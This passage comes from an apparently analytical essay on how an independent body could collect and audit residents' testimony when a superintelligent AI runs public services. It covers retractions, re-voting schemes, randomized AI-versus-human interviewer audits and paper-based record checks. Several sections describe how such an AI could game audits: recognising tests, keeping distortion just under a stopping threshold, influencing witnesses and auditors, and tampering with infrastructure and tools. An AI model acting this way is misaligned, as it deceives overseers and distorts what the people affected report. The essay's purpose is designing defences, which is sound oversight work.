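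The last option is a fixed revision window. An interviewer visits every witness again after three weeks, and the witness can confirm, withdraw or replace her report. The body releases nothing to the system until these visits are over, so the system has no earlier version to compare with the final one. Because every witness is visited, a visit doesn't reveal who wanted to change her report.

| Method | What it hides | Main weakness |
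|---|---|---|
| Batched deletions | Which person caused a change in the results | It gives little protection in small batches, and possibly for text |
| Dummy retractions | Whether a particular retraction was genuine | It loses good reports and fails against someone who knows the witness well |
| Fixed revision window | Whether a particular witness retracted | It doesn't help people who change their minds later |

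A fixed window seems best for the panel. For any later request, the body could delete the witness's transcript straight away, then carry out the rest in a batch with other requests just before the next release.

### Withdrawing after the system has acted

Suppose reports of cold evenings led the care homes to mend the heating, and one of the residents then withdraws hers. Nobody would want the homes to break the heating again. Once the system has acted on a report, withdrawal can mean several things:

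- Nobody uses the report in future decisions.
- The independent body deletes the transcript and every copy of it.
- Whoever holds totals, profiles or models based on the report removes its influence from them.
- The system reverses what it did because of the report.

Witnesses should always be able to withhold or retract their testimony, though deleting it can be difficult. European authorities questioned 764 organizations for the EDPB report and found that many had difficulty deleting data from back-ups. Some used ineffective methods to anonymize data instead of deleting it. Witnesses in Europe would need their testimony deleted, because removing names from a transcript isn't enough.

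When a person retracts a report, the system should also delete any profile it built from that report. The European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent* gives the example of a newsletter that tracks which articles a subscriber reads. If she withdraws her consent, the publisher has to delete both her details and the profile it built. In the region, a note that a witness is "lonely and easily persuaded" would be far more dangerous than her original rating, and an outsider would find it hard to confirm that the system had deleted it.

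Totals and averages are less of a problem. One person's rating can move an average of 2,000 ratings by no more than 0.005 points, and publishing a corrected average might expose her. Leaving past figures unchanged and excluding her report from new ones makes more sense.

Retractions can also bias the results. Suppose 2,000 witnesses average 6.4, and someone then presses 100 people who average 3 to withdraw their reports. The average of the remaining reports rises to about 6.6, although nobody's life has improved. US rules for drug trials require researchers to keep the data they collected before a participant withdrew, because a drug could look safer than it is if the people it harmed withdrew their data. The panel can give witnesses more control over their reports, but it should publish the number of retractions and treat them like refusals when it calculates the range of possible results.

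Decisions that affect a whole care home should usually stand when one witness withdraws. But if 30 of the panel's 200 prisoners withdraw in the same month, somebody should find out why before the system makes further changes based on their reports. Someone may have pressured them to testify or to retract. Before the first question, interviewers should explain that a retraction may not reverse every decision based on the report.

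### Letting the last report count

Some internet voting systems let people vote more than once and count only the last vote. A woman whose husband watches her vote can do as he says and vote again later. Estonia has used this approach for years. Lueks, Querejeta-Azurmendi and Troncoso (2020) report in *VoteAgain* that 44% of Estonia's electorate had used internet voting.

Re-voting protects her only if her husband can't tell that she has done it. Lueks and colleagues designed VoteAgain to hide this:

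1. Each time she votes, a polling authority checks her identity and gives her a token. It contains an encrypted voter number and an encrypted counter, which goes up by one with each vote.
2. She posts her encrypted choice on a public board, along with the contents of the token.
3. After voting closes, a server adds dummy ballots and shuffles everything. It then decrypts the voter numbers and counters, but not the choices.
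4. It groups the ballots by voter number and selects the last one in each group.
5. After the server has removed the dummy voters' ballots, officials decrypt the remaining choices and count them.

Without dummy ballots, a husband could order his wife to vote, say, 1,009 times, then look for a group of exactly that many ballots. If he didn't find one, he would know she had voted again.

An example from the paper shows how the dummies prevent this. Suppose two voters cast four ballots, and the husband has made his wife vote twice. If she obeyed him, the other voter also cast two ballots, so the groups have sizes 2 and 2. If she secretly voted once more, the sizes are 3 and 1. The server adds dummy groups of 1 and 3 in the first case, and of 2 and 2 in the second. The husband sees groups of 1, 2, 2 and 3 either way.

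Re-voting lets a voter do exactly what her coercer says and then change her vote later, whereas the fake codes described in the last section require her to deceive him and keep her real code hidden. But re-voting works only if he leaves her alone at some point between the coercion and the close of voting, and if he can't take or copy her means of identification. The polling authority and the server must also be honest, since either could help him find out whether she voted again. That is a lot to assume in a region where the system might control both.

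The panel can get a similar result on paper. At the second visit, every witness fills in a complete new form, even if she has nothing to change. Both forms carry the same random number, and each goes into a sealed envelope. The interviewer never learns whether she changed her answers, and only the second form counts. This works well for ratings. For a long spoken account, it would be more practical to ask every witness for corrections and to spend the same amount of time with those who have none.

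### When revision gives the system a second chance

Unlike an election, a person's account of her life has no fixed closing day. If witnesses can revise their reports at any time, whoever pressed them most recently has the advantage, and in the region this would often be the system. The system also has a better idea of whom to press, because neighbours may have seen the interviewer arrive.

Courts have often mistakenly believed confessions that had already been retracted, as Marty Tankleff's jury did. A rule that always counts the first report would repeat this mistake, but always counting the last one would reward anyone who kept pressuring a person to change their report.

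Whether to allow revision depends on how many people escape old pressure and how many come under new pressure. Suppose 10% of first reports are false because of pressure, and 70% of those witnesses correct them at the second visit, so 3% of all reports remain false. If the system uses the time between visits to distort 5% of the other reports, this adds 4.5 percentage points, for a total of 7.5%. That is still below the original 10%, but revision would do more harm than good if the system could distort more than about 7.8% of the others.

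Even this comparison may be too favourable to revision, because the system would push everyone the same way, while pressure from husbands, landlords and guards partly cancels out.

| Rule | What it protects against | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the first report | Pressure after the interview | People can't correct a report that they gave under pressure |
| Keep both versions | Changes that nobody notices | Anyone who obtains both can see what a witness changed |
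| Allow revisions only through the original human-run channel | Quick, large-scale changes through an app | The system can still influence people before the interviewer returns |

Keeping both the original and revised versions of each report would let auditors check whether revisions tend to go in one direction. Suppose 140 witnesses change their ratings at the second visit, 120 of them upwards. If the changes had no common cause, about 70 would go each way, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The pattern could still have arisen without coercion, for example if people had been in a bad mood when they first met the interviewer.

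The body could randomly assign half the witnesses to a second visit after three days and the other half to one after three weeks. If upward revisions were much more common after three weeks, auditors would have good reason to investigate what happened between the visits. They don't need to keep both versions of a report for long. A clerk who sees only numbered forms could count how many ratings rose and fell, then destroy the first set.

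For the panel, the safest arrangement seems to be a single second visit, in person, after which the count is final. The second visit should come soon after the first, so that the system has little time to identify the witnesses and influence them.

A short interval won't help the woman who leaves her partner two years later. She should be able to add a new, dated account, taken by a human interviewer as the first was. It wouldn't change the old count, but it would show how she now understands that year. If she first reported a 7 and now says it was a 3, she may have been sincere both times. The new account may be more accurate because she is no longer afraid, or less accurate because two years of conversations with the system have changed her memory. The body should keep both accounts unless she asks it to delete one, and auditors should not assume that the later one is true.

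## Auditing AI-run interviews against human-run ones

Human interviewers can visit a panel of 2,000 witnesses, but visiting 200,000 would take an enormous staff. A region that wanted to hear from that many people would probably use AI interviewers. The independent body would first need to know whether people describe their lives differently to an AI than to a human.

The body can audit AI-run interviews against human-run ones with a split-mode comparison. A mode is the way a witness is asked a question, such as on paper, by a human interviewer or by an AI interviewer. If the body assigns witnesses to modes at random, the groups should differ only by chance in how their lives are going. Any difference in their answers that is larger than chance would explain must come from the interviews or from who dropped out of them.

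### Setting up the comparison

1. The body draws witnesses from its own list, and a public lottery assigns each of them to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a paper form.
2. Witnesses decide whether to take part before they learn their mode. Otherwise, people who dislike talking to machines could refuse, and the AI group would contain only those who don't mind.
3. Everyone gets the same core questions in the same kind of room. If the human interviewer speaks, so does the AI. Wuttke and colleagues found that spoken and typed AI interviews produced different kinds of answers, but theirs also used different models and interfaces, so they couldn't tell which difference mattered.
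4. Before the first interview, the body publishes its analysis plan. The plan names the main question, the groups that the body will examine separately, the treatment of missing answers, and the gap that will stop the AI interviews.
5. Clerks who don't know which mode a witness had code any answers in free speech.
6. The body compares the groups as the lottery assigned them, including people who walked out.

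Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report a trial in which about 70,000 job applicants spoke to either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Their plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), is dated one day before the start date in their public trial registry entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025). Filing a plan keeps researchers from trying many analyses and publishing only the one they like. With a superintelligent system, it would also keep the system from suggesting a more flattering analysis once the results were in.

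Some of the applicants could choose their interviewer. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, the main comparison covers only the 53,660 applicants whom the lottery assigned directly to an AI or a human. An audit should also exclude people who chose their interviewer, because those who choose an AI may differ from those who choose a human.

Some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical trouble. Such losses can create a gap between the AI and human groups' averages even if the AI changed nobody's answer. Suppose the AI group would average 6.5 if everyone answered. If the tenth who would have averaged 4.7 walk out, the rest average 6.7. An interviewer could offer anyone who walks out a card with just the main question. If 10% of a group still give no rating, the group's true average could lie anywhere in a one-point range, which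 is too wide to settle a dispute over a 0.2-point gap.

### How many witnesses it takes

For two groups of equal size, the number of witnesses needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings, and δ is the smallest gap worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ. With σ = 2 on a scale of 0 to 10:

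| Gap to detect | Witnesses per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 250 |
| 0.2 points | 1,570 |
| 0.1 points | 6,270 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many witnesses. A gap of 0.2 isn't trivial, since it would appear if the AI moved one witness in ten by 2 points. With the existing panel of 2,000 split evenly between AI and human interviewers, the body could reliably detect only gaps of 0.25 or more. With the panel's 200 prisoners split the same way, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.8 or more. It could find smaller gaps by combining several rounds, as long as nobody updated the AI interviewer between them.

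An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the language model misled only the 2% of simulated users who would reward it. Suppose an AI interviewer persuades 2% of witnesses to change their rating from 3 to 8 and treats everyone else properly. The average rises by 0.1, and the body needs 6,270 witnesses per group to detect that. If 8% of witnesses would otherwise rate their lives at 3 or below, that share falls to 6%, which the body can detect with about 2,550 per group. The plan should therefore include the share of very low ratings as well as the average.

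### Deciding what gap is too large

A comparison may find no significant gap between AI-run and human-run interviews because its sample was too small. If the AI interviews continue until somebody proves a gap, anyone who wants them to continue has a reason to keep the audit small.

It would be better to require the AI interviewer to pass the audit. For example, the AI interviews may continue only if the 95% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between -0.2 and +0.2. If it lies entirely outside that range, they stop. If it is partly inside, the body uses only the human-run results and collects more data. An AI interviewer with no effect would have about a 60% chance of passing with 1,570 witnesses per group, and 80% with about 2,100.

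The 0.2-point limit depends on the decisions that the reports will inform and can't be derived from statistics. If a good new policy typically raises residents' ratings by 0.3 points, an interviewer that adds 0.2 could make a nearly worthless policy look successful, so the limit should be lower.

### One interviewer for everyone

Human interviewers affect answers too. For example, people may give higher ratings when answering a motherly interviewer than a brisk one. Such differences are called interviewer variance. *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* of the University of Michigan's survey guidelines measures them with r, the share of all variation in answers that lies between interviewers. This is also the correlation among answers given to the same interviewer.

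If each interviewer conducts m interviews, the variance of the survey's average grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m - 1)r

Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the number of independent interviews that they are worth. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, put typical median values of r below 0.02, though r can reach 0.20 or more. With r = 0.02, 1,000 interviews are worth the following:

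| Who conducts them | Interviews each | Design effect | Worth in independent interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 people | 20 | 1.38 | 725 |
| 5 unrelated AI interviewers | 200 | 4.98 | 201 |
| 1 AI interviewer | 1,000 | 20.98 | 48 |

However many interviews a single AI conducts, they never become worth more than 1/r, or 50.

Applying the formula to one AI is only an illustration, because it treats the AI as a random pick from a range of possible AI interviewers that differ from one another as much as human interviewers do. Nobody knows whether they differ that much. With r = 0.02 and a standard deviation of 2, an interviewer typically shifts answers by about 0.28 points. The shifts from fifty human interviewers largely cancel out, but one AI's shift affects every answer and recurs in every round. If the AI doesn't shift answers at all, its 1,000 interviews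 count as 1,000 independent interviews, but if it raises every answer by a point, the average will still be a point too high after a million interviews.

Because human interviewers differ in how they affect answers, the human group needs to be larger. If each interviewer conducts 20 interviews, the group needs about 2,170 witnesses instead of 1,570, and about 108 interviewers. The AI group can stay at 1,570 because the body wants to measure the shift caused by this particular AI. The body should also assign human interviewers to witnesses by lottery. Otherwise, a brisk interviewer who works in the poorest district will seem to make people unhappy.

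The value of r is probably not negligible for questions about happiness. *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?* compared 31,270 estimates of r from 28 countries and found that questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters were especially prone to interviewer effects. *What Drives Happiness?* (Stefkovics and Sik, 2022) found that interviewers accounted for a significant amount of the variation in answers about happiness in Hungary.

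In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters', and the applicants it interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. Consistency is especially useful in hiring because recruiters want to rank applicants, and a shift that affects everyone equally doesn't change the ranking. The region also wants to know how satisfied people are, and such a shift would make that measurement wrong by the same amount.

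### What earlier comparisons found

The mode of an interview can affect people's answers even when no AI is involved. *Happy talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2016) compared answers about well-being that people in the UK gave by telephone and face to face. Average life satisfaction was 7.80 among the 17,660 people interviewed by phone and 7.30 among the 59,117 interviewed in person.

That 0.49 gap is partly due to differences between the people interviewed by phone and those interviewed in person. The phone group was about ten years older on average and more often married. After Dolan and Kavetsos adjusted for such differences, the gap fell to 0.26, still about as large as the difference between people with a degree and people with no qualifications. The survey didn't choose who got a call at random, since addresses with a known phone number could get a call instead of a visit. Some of the 0.26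 may therefore reflect differences between the two groups that the data don't cover, such as household income.

Life circumstances also tended to have a stronger link with well-being in the face-to-face interviews. The region therefore couldn't correct for interview mode by subtracting a fixed number from every answer, because the right correction for an unemployed man might differ from the one for a retired teacher.

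The UK result is surprising because the more distant mode got the happier answers. Most of the earlier work that Dolan and Kavetsos review suggests that people present themselves in a better light the closer the interviewer is. In one trial, about 200 patients filled in a health questionnaire at home and were then randomly assigned either to do so again or to answer an interviewer at the clinic. Those who met the interviewer reported better health. *Comparability of web and telephone survey modes* (2017) found a similar pattern in Luxembourg, where people were more likely to report low well-being online than by phone. Because these results conflict, it would be unwise to guess how people will answer an AI from how distant it seems.

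The standard set by human interviewers can also shift. Baseler and Chen (2026) surveyed small business owners in Uganda, randomly varying whether the interview was by phone and whether the owner had spoken to the interviewer before. Neither changed average answers much, but people gave more socially desirable answers to interviewers they hadn't met. If the region used familiar interviewers one year and strangers the next, the gap between AI and human interviews might change even if the AI stayed the same.

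Few trials have directly compared AI and human interviewers so far. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) studied typed interviews with 41 university students about times they had needed help with their studies. Each student was randomly assigned to either an AI or a trained but non-expert human. The AI asked 31 questions on average and the humans asked 14, mostly because the AI took 3 seconds to produce a question and the humans took 39. Students wrote about 65% more in total to the AI.

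Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.6 for the AI interviews and 3.8 for the human ones, which isn't a significant difference. But the confidence interval ran from 0.71 points worse for the AI to 0.36 better, and Guven and colleagues caution that failing to detect a difference doesn't show there was none. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. Skipping may feel less rude with a machine, or the AI's many follow-ups may have become tedious.

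The trial measured how much people wrote and how detailed and relevant it was. It didn't measure bias in what people say about their lives. A student could make a miserable term sound far too cheerful and still give a specific, relevant answer. Even if the students had rated their lives, a trial with groups of this size could reliably detect only a gap of about 1.75 points or more.

On the first day, the AI repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview. Guven and colleagues discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and revised the system. This is reasonable for a prototype, but the region's audit should count such days because they would affect residents.

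### A gap doesn't show which mode is right

Suppose a witness's answer is the sum of three things:

answer = how her life feels to her + earlier influence on her report + effect of the mode

With random assignment, the first two are the same on average in both groups, so they cancel out:

gap = effect of the AI interviewer - effect of the human interviewer

If the gap between AI-run and human-run interviews is 0.3, the AI may be raising people's scores or the human interviewers may be lowering them. Adding the paper form gives a second gap but also a third unknown effect, so there is always one more unknown than there are gaps.

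When one interview mode draws more negative or embarrassing answers than the other, its answers aren't necessarily more accurate, even if people tend to hide such things. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of 188 people who discussed a sensitive topic with a chatbot, found that people tend to reveal more personal information than they need to. The extra disclosure also makes the witness easier to identify.

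A gap between AI-run and human-run interviews can also arise when answers are scored. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an early AI phone interviewer that sometimes accepted an ambiguous answer and chose which answer option it matched. If a resident says "not too bad, considering", an AI might enter a 7 where a human interviewer would enter a 5. To check for this, people can listen to a sample of audio recordings from both modes and score the answers again. If the gap disappears, it came from the original scoring.

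The other checks need evidence from outside the interview.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A second interview, by a human | Whether the AI's effect lasts after the conversation | Whether a consistent answer is true |
| Records, such as the date of a repair | Which mode gets more facts right | How the events felt |
| A known event, such as a week without heating | Whether each mode picks up a change for the worse | How far ratings ought to have fallen |
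| Behaviour, such as asking to move to another ward | Whether people act as their answers suggest | Anything about people who can't act or don't dare to |

Jabarian and Henkel could check their results against whether the people hired turned up and stayed. No comparable outside check exists for life satisfaction. The closest option is for the body to ask every witness a few factual questions, such as how many nights she spent in hospital, and compare the answers with records. If witnesses interviewed by the AI got these wrong more often than those interviewed by humans, that would count against the AI, although an interviewer could be good at eliciting dates and still be bad at eliciting feelings. The records are useful only if the system can't alter them, which the next section discusses.

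Second interviews are the easiest check to arrange because a human interviewer already returns to every witness after the first report. Suppose that at the first visit, witnesses average 6.4 with a human and 6.9 with the AI. If both groups average 6.4 at the second visit, the AI probably changed only what people said to it. If the AI group still averages 6.9, the interview may have changed how they see their lives, much as the agreeable chatbot in an earlier section left people with false memories a week later. They may also be trying to stay consistent with their first answers. Either way, the region should worry more about the second result, because giving people a chance to revise their reports wouldn't undo the effect.

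### Systems that recognize a test

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had equipped its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The cars ran cleanly during a test and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. An AI interviewer, or a system able to influence it, could likewise be neutral only when it recognized an audit.

Language models can already recognize many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. People doing the same task reached 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

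There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Researchers then suppressed some of the internal activity associated with that recognition, and the model behaved worse in some tests. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will treat residents as well as it treats testers.

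The split-mode comparison has an advantage here because it can use real interviews. An AI audited every March could pass by being neutral only in March. But if a lottery sends one witness in ten to a human all year round, nothing distinguishes an audited AI interview from any other, so the AI has to be neutral all the time to pass, as the region wants.

One way a capable system can still cheat is to keep its distortion small, for example by aiming for 0.1 to stay under a limit of 0.2. With 1,570 witnesses per group, it would pass only about 27% of the time, but the body would almost never have grounds to stop it. Most audits would be inconclusive, so the body would collect more data. With four rounds combined, or 6,280 witnesses per group, the AI would pass about 80% of the time, because a gap of 0.1 is within the limit. That much data would usually also show that the gap isn't zero, so the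 body should publish the size of the gap along with the verdict.

The system can also distort testimony in the human-run interviews to match the AI-run ones. If it learned which witnesses would meet a human, it could spend the week before improving their mood, and the gap between the groups would close. The lottery should therefore assign each witness a mode as late as possible, ideally when the witness is already in the interview room. Equipping the room for all the modes would also prevent an onlooker from inferring the mode from who came to the door.

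### Coached witnesses

A factory that can prepare for an inspection may be able to hide violations. BusinessWeek's *Secrets, Lies, and Sweatshops* (2006) describes a Chinese pen maker that supplied Walmart, whose inspectors had caught it three times underpaying workers. According to a manager there, the company hired a consultant who advised it to forge convincing records and to get workers with grievances out of the factory on the day of the next inspection. The factory passed, although the manager said it had changed none of its practices. The same article describes factories that coached workers on how to answer inspectors.

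A split-mode comparison can miss coaching because coaching usually affects both groups. If a care-home manager persuades 30% of residents to say 8 when they would have said 5, the averages for the AI and the human interviewers both rise by 0.9 points, and the gap between them stays at zero. An AI interviewer that accurately recorded coached answers would therefore pass the audit.

Short notice helps, and so does taking witnesses somewhere the manager can't follow. Interviewers in every mode can ask witnesses whether anyone has talked to them about the interview, and clerks can look for unusual phrases that many residents of one home share. A shared phrase isn't proof of coaching, since people who live together pick up each other's expressions.

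People who have left can say what current residents may not dare to. If current residents rate a home at 8 and recent leavers remember it as a 5, somebody should investigate, although the gap could arise because unhappy people are more likely to leave. This is less of a problem for the prison, where sentence length largely determines who leaves. But even former prisoners may be careful about what they say if the system still decides whether they get a flat.

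### Auditors who stop looking

In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on randomly chosen factories. Each factory got an auditor by lottery, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

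The region could copy all three measures, and it should also replace auditors regularly. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had inspected before.

A superintelligent system could influence auditors by persuasion alone, without paying them. If an audit found a gap of 0.3, the system could argue, perhaps correctly, that the human interviewers were inexperienced, that it had rained that month, and that the AI group contained more newlyweds. A stopping rule that the body published in advance works even if the auditors find this explanation convincing, because the AI interviews stop before the discussion begins. The system should submit its explanation in writing to people who weren't involved in the audit.

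Auditors may also hand their judgment to an AI tool without noticing. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, had a customized version of ChatGPT interview software workers, and analysed 66 submissions. The researchers received the AI's summaries instead of the conversations, and stress that they couldn't check whether the summaries were faithful. Two summaries covered a different topic from the one on the participant's questionnaire. An auditor with only summaries like these would be relying on the AI interviewer's account of its own work. Auditors need the witnesses' own ratings and a sample of the recordings to review inside the independent body.

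Running an AI tool many times on the same material adds little independent evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times each. In one set of tests, the ten judgments were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones, calculated with the same formula used for interviewers. The models were judging test items rather than testimony, but an auditor who sees an AI reach the same verdict ten times should be wary of counting it as ten opinions.

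The body can check its auditors by planting errors in the data. It might add 0.3 points to every rating from the AI group in some auditors' copies and see who reports the gap. An auditor who misses it may be careless, captured or dependent on a faulty tool, and the body can replace them without finding out which.

### When both modes agree and both are wrong

Comparing AI-run interviews with human-run ones can't detect influence that happened before the interviews, no matter how strong it was or how many witnesses take part. If the system has spent ten years teaching residents to expect very little, and this has raised everyone's ratings by a point, witnesses will sincerely give the same raised ratings to both interviewers. Subtracting one set of ratings from the other then removes the earlier influence along with the witnesses' true feelings. A later section covers how to detect and prevent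 such influence.

Earlier influence by the system can also create a misleading gap between AI-run and human-run interviews. If the system has taught people that machines keep secrets and human interviewers gossip, witnesses may speak freely to the AI and say as little as possible to a person. The AI interviews might then seem more honest, and records of repairs and hospital stays might even confirm it. A region that dismissed its human interviewers in response would lose the only group it could compare the AI against.

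## Keeping records independent when AI runs the infrastructure

The reported figures can be wrong even when every interview goes well. Suppose a care-home resident rates yesterday evening at 3. That rating has to pass from the interview room to the independent body, and then into the totals that the system receives. If the system runs the region's public services, it may also run most of the infrastructure that carries the rating.

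### The path of one report

The resident writes her rating on a paper form. The interviewer seals the form in an envelope and takes it to the body's office with the day's other forms. A clerk scans it, a computer stores the result, and a program calculates the totals.

| What the report relies on | What an AI running it could see | What it could change or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Who entered the interview room, and for how long | It could turn off the heating, or jam a door so that the interview has to wait |
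| Power | When the office is counting | It could cut the supply on the day of the count |
| Paper | The questions, before any witness hears them | It could reword some copies, or mark them to trace who filled in which |
| Transport | Where the interviewer stopped | It could lose a box of forms, or deliver it after the deadline |
| Scanning | Every answer, and the handwriting | It could record a 3 as an 8, or reject a form as unreadable |
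| Storage | Every record, including withdrawn ones | It could alter old records or restore deleted ones |
| Software | How each answer affects the totals | It could give unhappy groups too little weight |
| Staff pay | Who works for the body, and who is short of money | It could pay awkward auditors late until they leave |

The body can replace some of these services cheaply. It could buy paper from outside the region, print its own forms on an old press, and have two people carry the envelopes in a locked box. It should not assume that disconnecting a computer puts it out of the system's reach. In several incidents in 2026, AI developers assumed that isolation would hold, and it failed.

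Losing forms can distort the results as much as altering them. If forms from unhappy care homes are lost in transit, the average rises even though every remaining form is genuine, just as it does when unhappy witnesses withdraw. Each interviewer should keep a paper tally of completed forms so the office can compare it with the number that arrive.

### Checking the result instead of the software

Some voting machines in the United States used to record votes only electronically, so a software fault could change who won without leaving a trace. In response, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a rule called software independence in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*. A voting system satisfies this rule if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result.

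In a later paper with the same title, Rivest (2008) explains that finding every error in a large program is effectively impossible. He advises people to "verify the election results, not the voting system". A system depends on its software if someone who could secretly replace all of that software could then change the winner without fear of detection.

Scanned paper ballots pass this test. The scanner may miscount, but people can count the same ballots by hand. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without rerunning the election, as they usually can with paper ballots.

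If the list of who has voted is electronic and nobody keeps a paper record of each voter, officials have to trust the software to know how many ballots there should be, even when the ballots are on paper. In the region, the interviewers' paper tallies serve the same purpose as a paper record of voters, by showing how many testimonies there should be without relying on software.

Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, formalize the rule mathematically and point out that it depends on the checks available. A check that nobody can afford, or that the law forbids, offers no protection. The region would gain nothing from keeping the boxes of forms if only the system's own engineers could open them.

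They also cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check a machine's printout of their choices and are unlikely to notice altered votes. A witness should therefore mark the paper herself before any machine reads it. If she taps her answers into a tablet that then prints a form, the paper may repeat the tablet's error.

The rule covers what happens after she has written the 3. Rivest gives the example of a voting machine that shows one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others. This could sway voters, but software independence doesn't cover it, because there is no correct result until they have chosen.

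### Comparing digital records with paper

A panel of 2,000 hardly needs a scanner. Clerks can sort the forms for each question into eleven piles, one for each rating from 0 to 10, and count the piles in an afternoon. For a survey of 200,000 people, the body would probably want digital records, and it could check them as follows:

1. The body scans the numbered forms and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file.
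2. A public draw, like the one that picks the witnesses, selects 300 form numbers.
3. Clerks take those 300 forms out of storage and compare them with the file.

If somebody has altered 1% of the digital records, 300 comparisons have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record, by the same arithmetic used for finding residents missing from the sampling frame. The fingerprint has to come before the draw, because otherwise the system could correct the 300 chosen records before the clerks checked them.

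A rating can change by at most 10 points, so altering 1% of the records moves the average by at most 0.1 points. If all 300 comparisons match, the body can be 95% confident that altered records aren't distorting the average by more than that.

Small groups need their own checks. Suppose the survey includes 500 prisoners and the system raises 100 of their ratings by 5 points. The prisoners' average rises by one point, but the altered ratings are only 0.05% of the file, so 300 comparisons across the region would have only about a 14% chance of finding any of them. Checking all 500 prisoners' forms would find all 100 changes.

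US states such as Colorado use a more flexible check called a risk-limiting audit. Officials set a risk limit, the largest chance they will accept of confirming the wrong winner. They then draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count becomes the result.

One version for two candidates keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 2w, where w is the reported winner's share of the vote, and each ballot for the other candidate multiplies it by 2(1 - w). With a risk limit of 5%, the audit can stop when the score reaches 20. If the reported winner really has 60% of the vote, this takes about 150 ballots on average, but at 52% it takes about 3,800. The number of ballots needed depends on how close the election was and hardly at all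 on how many people voted.

Testimony has no winner, so the body has to choose a claim to audit, such as "care-home residents rate their evenings at 6 or more on average". If the digital records for the homes average 7.0, the claim could be false only if somebody had altered at least 10% of them. That would be unlikely if clerks checked 29 paper forms and all of them matched the digital records. If the records average 6.1, altering 1% could be enough to make the claim false, and the clerks would need about 300 matching forms. If a form doesn't match, the clerks should check more, and if doubts remain, they should re-enter all the ratings from paper.

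All of this assumes that the paper records are genuine. Jamroga and colleagues warn that ballots aren't reliable evidence if someone may have replaced, added or lost some. They suggest, among other checks, comparing the seal on each ballot box with a photograph taken at the polling place, and questioning everyone who has held the box if the seal looks disturbed.

A system that can forge handwriting could probably forge a photograph too. The body could use carbon paper to make two copies of each form and send them by different routes to custodians who don't know each other. The system would then have to find and alter both. But someone would also have twice as much paper to steal, which makes it more important to keep names off the forms and to destroy them after the audit.

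Paper checks also work much better for ratings than for conversation. Clerks can confirm that a typed transcript matches a tape, but two honest clerks may disagree about whether "the evenings drag" belongs under "loneliness."

### Tools that hide their own faults

A clerk who compares a form with its digital record probably reads the record on a screen. If the system controls the screen's software, it can display a 3 when the file contains an 8.

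Thompson described an extreme form of this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the lecture he gave in 1984 on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into machine code, which very few people can. Compilers are programs too, so an existing compiler usually compiles each new one. Thompson exploited this in three steps:

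1. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords.
2. He altered it again so that, whenever it compiled a compiler, it inserted both alterations into the new one.
3. He then removed both alterations from the source code.

Someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong, but every compiler they built from it would still contain the fault, because the old compiler would put it back.

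According to the notes *Trusting Trust*, Thompson actually put hidden code like this in a compiler. A colleague discovered it because a mistake in the code made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Nobody should count on a superintelligent system to make a similar mistake.

Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is free of malicious code. This advice helps little if the system has written most of the region's software.

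The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling. You compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different maker, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the source code fully determines what the compiler does and neither compiler has been tampered with, the final program should exactly match the one the suspect compiler produces from that source code, so any difference needs explaining.

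The method fails if both compilers contain the same hidden fault. Similarly, Rivest thinks running voting systems from several vendors side by side would be difficult in practice and unlikely to solve the problem.

Adding more audit tools reduces risk less when the tools share an origin. If two tools each have an independent 10% chance of hiding a fault, there is a 1% chance that both will hide it. But if there is a 5% chance that the system has tampered with every tool the auditors can buy, adding more tools can't reduce the risk below 5%.

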